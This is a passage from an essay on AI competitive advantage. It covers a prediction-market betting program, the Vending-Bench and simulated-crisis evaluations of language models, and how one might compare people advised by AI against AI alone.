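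The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat. His program had already taken the easiest profits, and people with similar programs had begun to compete for the rest. Much of his advantage came from speed. A person might need several hours to find one mispriced bet, while the program could work through hundreds of markets a week. That speed is much less profitable against other fast programs, as the shrinking-edge version of the thesis predicts. But he kept the $1.94 million, and even a brief advantage can matter for a long time where early gains bring lasting power, as they did in Peru.

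Developers have also built artificial tests of competition. In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. In other tests, researchers have had models play national leaders in simulated crises. The vending machine's customers follow written rules, so doing well shows that a model can keep a long job in order and learn a fixed pattern of demand. A crisis game can show whether a model tends to threaten or back down, but not whether a threat would have worked on a real government, because the other side's reactions come from another model, the players or an umpire.

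To measure a machine's advantage over people with good tools, such a game would need to compare people alone, a model alone, and people advised by the same model. If the advised people did as well as the model alone, Barak and Edelman's firm with a human chief executive and AI advisers would be at little disadvantage against a firm run entirely by AI. In chess, people advised by an engine once did as well as the engine alone, but a few years later they no longer did.
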